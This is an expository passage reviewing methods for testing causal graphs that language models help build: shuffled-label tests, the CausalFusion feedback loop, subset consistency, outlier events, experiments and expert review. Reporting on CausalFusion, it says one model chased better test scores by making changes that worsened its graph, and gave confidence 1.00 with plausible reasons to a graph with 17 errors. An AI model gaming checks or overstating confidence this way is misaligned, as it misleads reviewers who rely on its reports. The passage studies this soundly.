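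Extra arrows make it easier for a graph to pass independence tests. For example, adding A → C to the chain links every pair of variables, which leaves no independence to test. Language models tend to draw too many arrows, so it is also useful to check for unnecessary ones. For each arrow, a program tests whether the cause and effect are still dependent given the effect's other direct causes. With enough data, this test reveals that the arrow smoking → cough is false, because smoking provides no further information about coughing once bronchitis and pollen are fixed.

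A larger graph implies many independences, and real data usually violate some of them. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, judge the number of violations by comparison with random graphs:

1. Count how many of the graph's implied independences the data violate.
2. Keep the arrows where they are, shuffle the variable names among the nodes, and count again. Repeat this many times.
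3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. If the share is above a threshold such as 5 percent, the graph is not clearly better than random, and the test counts it as falsified.

Some graphs are too simple for this test. The chain's three variables can be arranged in six ways, two of which keep B in the middle and so imply the same independence. Even with perfect data, a third of the shuffled graphs would match the original. The smoking graph's variables can be arranged in 120 ways, and no other arrangement is in the same equivalence class as the original, so the test can work. But the same graph with smoking → bronchitis reversed would pass just as easily.

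Eulig and colleagues tried the test on three real datasets with accepted graphs. The data violated 8 percent of the independences implied by the Sachs protein graph, 22 percent for a graph of cloud services and 50 percent for a graph of cars' fuel consumption. If a graph is correct, a valid test at the 5 percent level should still wrongly report about 5 percent of its independences as violated. All three graphs did better than shuffled ones.

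Doing better than random is weak evidence that a graph is right. In the simulations, the test consistently rejected graphs only once they had about 1.5 errors per true arrow, which is more than the 1.0 that a graph with no arrows would have. On the real datasets, it rejected graphs with 0.5 errors per arrow. Eulig and colleagues describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)".

The evidence is weaker still when the graph was built from the same data used to test it. PC builds its graph to match the independences it finds, so testing those again adds little. Eulig and colleagues point out that support can come only from independences that the algorithm did not use and that do not follow from the ones it used. Testing on new patients would show whether PC's results were flukes of one sample, but a hidden common cause would bias the results in both samples in the same way.

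### CausalFusion: letting the model respond to the tests

*CausalFusion*, by Casadei, Bhaduri and colleagues at Amazon, describes a system that gives the results of these tests to a language model as feedback. The model first drafts a graph from the variables' names and descriptions. A program then reports which of the graph's implied independences the data violate, which arrows look unnecessary, and how the graph compares with shuffled versions. The model revises the graph, explains the changes and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. The loop stops when the score reaches 0.80 or after five rounds.

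The model can reject test results, and its instructions describe when they may be unreliable, such as when the data are noisy or an important cause is missing.

Casadei and colleagues used two datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen. One came from Amazon's delivery stations and had eight variables, including package volume, backlog and the hours a station spends at full capacity. Amazon's experts drew the reference graph. The other came from a simulated online shop and had seven variables. The table shows the structural Hamming distance (SHD, lower is better) of each model's first and final graphs.

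| Data | Model | First graph | Final graph | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery stations | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Delivery stations | Nova Pro | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Delivery stations | Nova Premier | 11 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Online shop | Nova Pro | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Online shop | Nova Premier | 5 | 18 | 0.95 |

PC scored 25 on the delivery data and 20 on the shop data, and LiNGAM scored 22 and 15. The models' first graphs already had most of the advantage over these algorithms. The feedback improved Nova Pro's graphs, made little difference to Claude's and made Nova Premier's much worse. The shop has only 21 pairs of variables, so Nova Premier's final graph, with an SHD of 18, was wrong about nearly all of them. On the delivery data, the experts' list of effects contains seven arrows, so a graph with no arrows would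 score 7, only one worse than Claude.

Casadei and colleagues report that Nova Premier put much more emphasis on improving the test results than the other models did. This emphasis can lead to wrong changes, because one easy way to reduce violations is to add arrows until the graph implies few independences that the data could violate.

One published log shows how hard the feedback is to interpret. In the fourth round on the delivery data, five of the six arrows in Nova Pro's graph matched the experts' list, but the data violated 68 percent of the independences the graph implied. Nova Pro then deleted the arrow from upstream backlog to hours at capacity, which the tests had flagged. The deletion was right according to the experts, who say upstream backlog affects hours at capacity only through the backlog inside the station. But Nova Pro did not add the two missing arrows along that path.

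### Comparing graphs of overlapping subsets

Another check is to run the discovery algorithm several times, each time leaving out some variables. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and it has enough data, the resulting graphs should all be consistent with one larger graph.

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the PC algorithm produces contradictory results from different sets of variables. Given X, Y and Z₁, it finds a collider at Y and draws X → Y. Given X, Y and Z₂, it finds that Y and Z₂ are independent, puts the collider at X and draws Y → X. The contradiction arises because Y and Z₂ happen to be independent even though the true graph connects them. Data from more patients would not reveal the mistake, because the two variables really are independent.

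Faller and colleagues turned such contradictions into a score by counting how often results from the subsets disagree about the effect of one variable on another. They ran RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, on 100 simulated datasets. Graphs with higher scores tended to have more errors, and the correlation between the score and SHD was 0.52 after adjusting for how dense the true graph was. When the researchers used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they picked the better one for 68 percent of the datasets and the worse one for 28 percent.

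The score evaluates the algorithm rather than any particular graph. An algorithm can find the true graph when it has all the variables and still produce a graph that contradicts it when given only some of them. An algorithm can also produce graphs that are consistent but useless. Faller and colleagues describe a procedure whose graphs never contradict one another. It orders the variables by how unpredictable each one is, links every pair in that order and allows for a hidden cause of each pair.

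If each prompt contains only two variable names, a language model will give much the same answer whichever other variables are in the study, so its consistency across subsets is equally uninformative. Comparing subsets can therefore test the parts of a refined graph that came from the algorithm, but it reveals little about arrows the model supplied this way.

### Why a stable answer can be wrong

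Researchers can also rerun the whole procedure on resampled data, with reworded prompts or with different models. An arrow that appears in only half the runs deserves little trust, but one that appears in every run may still be wrong, because rerunning reveals only errors that vary between runs.

For example, PC can reverse the arrow between Y and Z in the chain X → Y → Z when the sample is small. With coefficients of 0.2 and a 5 percent significance level, the test would miss the dependence between X and Z in about 86 percent of new samples of 500 people, so the wrong arrow would look very stable.

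Language models can repeat their mistakes too. Casadei and colleagues ran CausalFusion 20 times on the shop data with each model. Nova Premier's results were the most repeatable, with an average of 2.0 different graphs per round, compared with 2.2 for Nova Pro and 16.4 for Claude. But Nova Premier's graphs had by far the most errors in the main tests, and Nova Pro's had the fewest.

Changing the prompt or the model is a stronger check than repeating the same question. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, agreement across prompts and models was also a better check than the confidence models stated. But different models share much of their training text and receive the same variable descriptions. If a description omits whether a hospital measured severity before or after treatment, several models may give the same wrong answer.

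### Good predictions from a wrong graph

When there is no reference graph, researchers sometimes test whether the refined graph helps to predict an outcome. Batool and colleagues tested LLM-CR, their conflict-resolution method, this way on 4,630 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. They predicted which patients had lung cancer using the variables that were direct causes of it in the graph.

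LLM-CR had an AUC of 0.784, which means that a randomly chosen patient with lung cancer received a higher risk score than one without it 78 percent of the time. The next best method scored 0.645 and PC scored 0.535. LLM-CR's yes-or-no predictions were weaker. It found every patient with cancer, but its accuracy was only 0.569, compared with 0.673 for PC. LLM-CR's accuracy and its precision of 0.539 imply that about half the patients had cancer and that it flagged about 94 percent of all patients. A different cut-off might have produced better predictions from the same risk scores.

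Even a perfect AUC would not show that the arrows were right, because an effect can predict its cause well. Suppose bronchitis has a correlation of 0.3 with smoking and 0.6 with coughing. Smoking alone explains 9 percent of the variation in bronchitis, while coughing explains 36 percent. A graph that wrongly shows coughing as a cause of bronchitis will predict bronchitis better than one that correctly shows only smoking as a cause. But a doctor who relied on the wrong graph might try to cure bronchitis by suppressing the cough. Batool and colleagues acknowledge that this test evaluates prediction "rather than causal correctness".

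### Unusual events as natural experiments

Ordinary records sometimes contain an event that works like an experiment. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that a mildly unusual value rarely causes an extremely unusual one. It scores each value by −log p, where p is the probability of a value at least that extreme.

Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, and a fault at A produces a value that normally occurs once in 100,000 observations. The disturbance weakens as it spreads, so B's value is a 1-in-1,000 event and C's is a 1-in-100 event. The scores for A, B and C are 11.5, 6.9 and 4.6. The fault explains A's value, and in the true graph B and C each have a cause with a more unusual value, so no unusual value is left unexplained.

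The reversed chain C → B → A implies the same independences, but it can't easily explain this event. The fault was at A, so C should have been normal, yet its score is 4.6. B's score is also 2.3 higher than that of its supposed cause, C. The unexplained total is 6.9, and for two variables the p-value is

e^(−6.9) × (1 + 6.9) ≈ 0.008

A single event is therefore enough to reject a graph that no independence test could distinguish from the true one. In this example, the p-value is the same even if the analyst knows that the fault struck one variable but not which one. The event must be identified from another source, such as a maintenance log, because choosing it for looking unusual in the data would bias the test. This version of the test assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one path, and estimating such small probabilities takes a lot of data.

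Orchard and colleagues tried their tests on faults in a cloud-computing application. Engineers often build a causal graph of such a system by reversing the map of which service calls which. This graph passed Eulig and colleagues' shuffled-label test in every setting, but during heavy traffic the outlier tests rejected it for almost every fault. For a laboratory device whose structure is well understood, the outlier tests rejected the given graph no more often than expected by chance.

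### What one experiment settles

An experiment can determine the direction of an edge between A and B when observational data cannot. The researcher sets A, for example by random assignment, and checks whether B changes.

| Result of setting A | If A and B are directly linked and have no hidden common cause | If the link is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| B changes | A → B | A affects B, perhaps only through other variables |
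| B does not change | B → A | B may cause A, a hidden variable may affect both, or the effect may be too small to detect |

To show that A affects B directly, the researcher must also hold the variables between them fixed. The experiment must not affect B except through A. For example, a programme to stop people smoking would be a poor test of the edge smoking → bronchitis if it also treated their lungs.

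One experiment can orient several edges. Suppose the true graph is A ← B ← C ← D and observational data leave all three edges undirected. If the researcher sets A, B does not change, which shows only that B causes A. If the researcher sets C instead, B changes and D does not, so the edges run D → C → B. The edge between B and A must then point to A, because the observational data have already ruled out a collider at B.

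In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Deb, Shah and Krishnan compared two language models with a simple rule for choosing experiments. Under the rule, PC learns a graph, and the program then sets the value of the variable with the most undirected edges. If a neighbour's average shifts by more than 0.5, the arrow points to that neighbour. The variables had no meaningful names, so the models could not rely on recalled facts. The table shows F1 for directed edges, averaged over six levels of difficulty.

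| Method | Without experiments | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with the simple rule | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Random graph | 0.24 | not applicable |

Experiments tripled PC's score but did not help either language model. Each experiment had only 10 to 25 samples, so even the simple rule made mistakes. With 15 experimental samples, 25 observational ones and a variance of 1, an unaffected variable's average would shift by more than 0.5 by chance about one time in eight.

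Newer models can investigate more complicated systems, but not reliably. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, whose output had fallen. A model had 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a repair. The variables had realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so a model that relied on background knowledge would often be wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable repair and explanation in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. No model could reliably repair a system with two independent faults. This task is much harder than finding the direction of one edge, so the scores don't show how well these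 models would do on single edges.

A language model's background knowledge can still help to choose experiments when the variable names are informative. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called LeGIT, which prompts GPT-4o to list the variables most likely to be root causes. The first experiments set the values of those variables, and a numerical method called GIT chooses the targets of later experiments. The next table compares the SHD of the final graphs from LeGIT, from GIT alone, and from targets chosen by five people with postgraduate training.

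| Network | GIT alone | People | GPT-4o, then GIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Child | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Insurance | 16.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Alarm | 19.6 | 22.6 | 17.4 |

These are averages of five runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. With half as much experimental data, GPT-4o's suggestions led to about 6 fewer errors on Alarm and 4 fewer on Insurance than GIT alone. GPT-4o may have memorised these public networks, which would have made good targets easier to choose. A bad suggestion may waste an experiment, but the harm is limited because the experimental results still determine the arrows.

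### Asking an expert

When experiments are impossible, an expert may know something that isn't in the data. A doctor can check whether patients started smoking before they developed bronchitis, whether the hospital recorded severity on admission or a week later, and whether an important cause is missing. These facts can settle the direction of an edge when no independence test can. But experts can also be wrong, as the cloud-service graph shows.

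Zheng and colleagues built causal-learn+, an online platform where software agents prepare data, recommend algorithms and explain the results, while causal claims depend on the algorithms, their stated assumptions and the decisions of users or experts. They demonstrate it on personality data, but a demonstration can't show how often reviewers catch a wrong arrow.

The model's explanations could make review less effective. A language model can write a plausible mechanism for a false arrow, and a reviewer who reads it first may judge how plausible it sounds instead of looking for independent evidence. In CausalFusion, Nova Premier's output included reasons for its changes and a confidence of 1.00 in a graph with 17 errors, so such a reviewer would have little warning that the graph was wrong.

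A hospital could reduce this risk by asking experts for their own answers before showing them the model's. It could also measure how carefully they review by reversing a few well-established arrows and adding them to the list. If the experts accept three of ten reversed arrows, their approval of the remaining arrows is weak evidence that those are correct, especially for arrows that are less familiar than the reversed ones.
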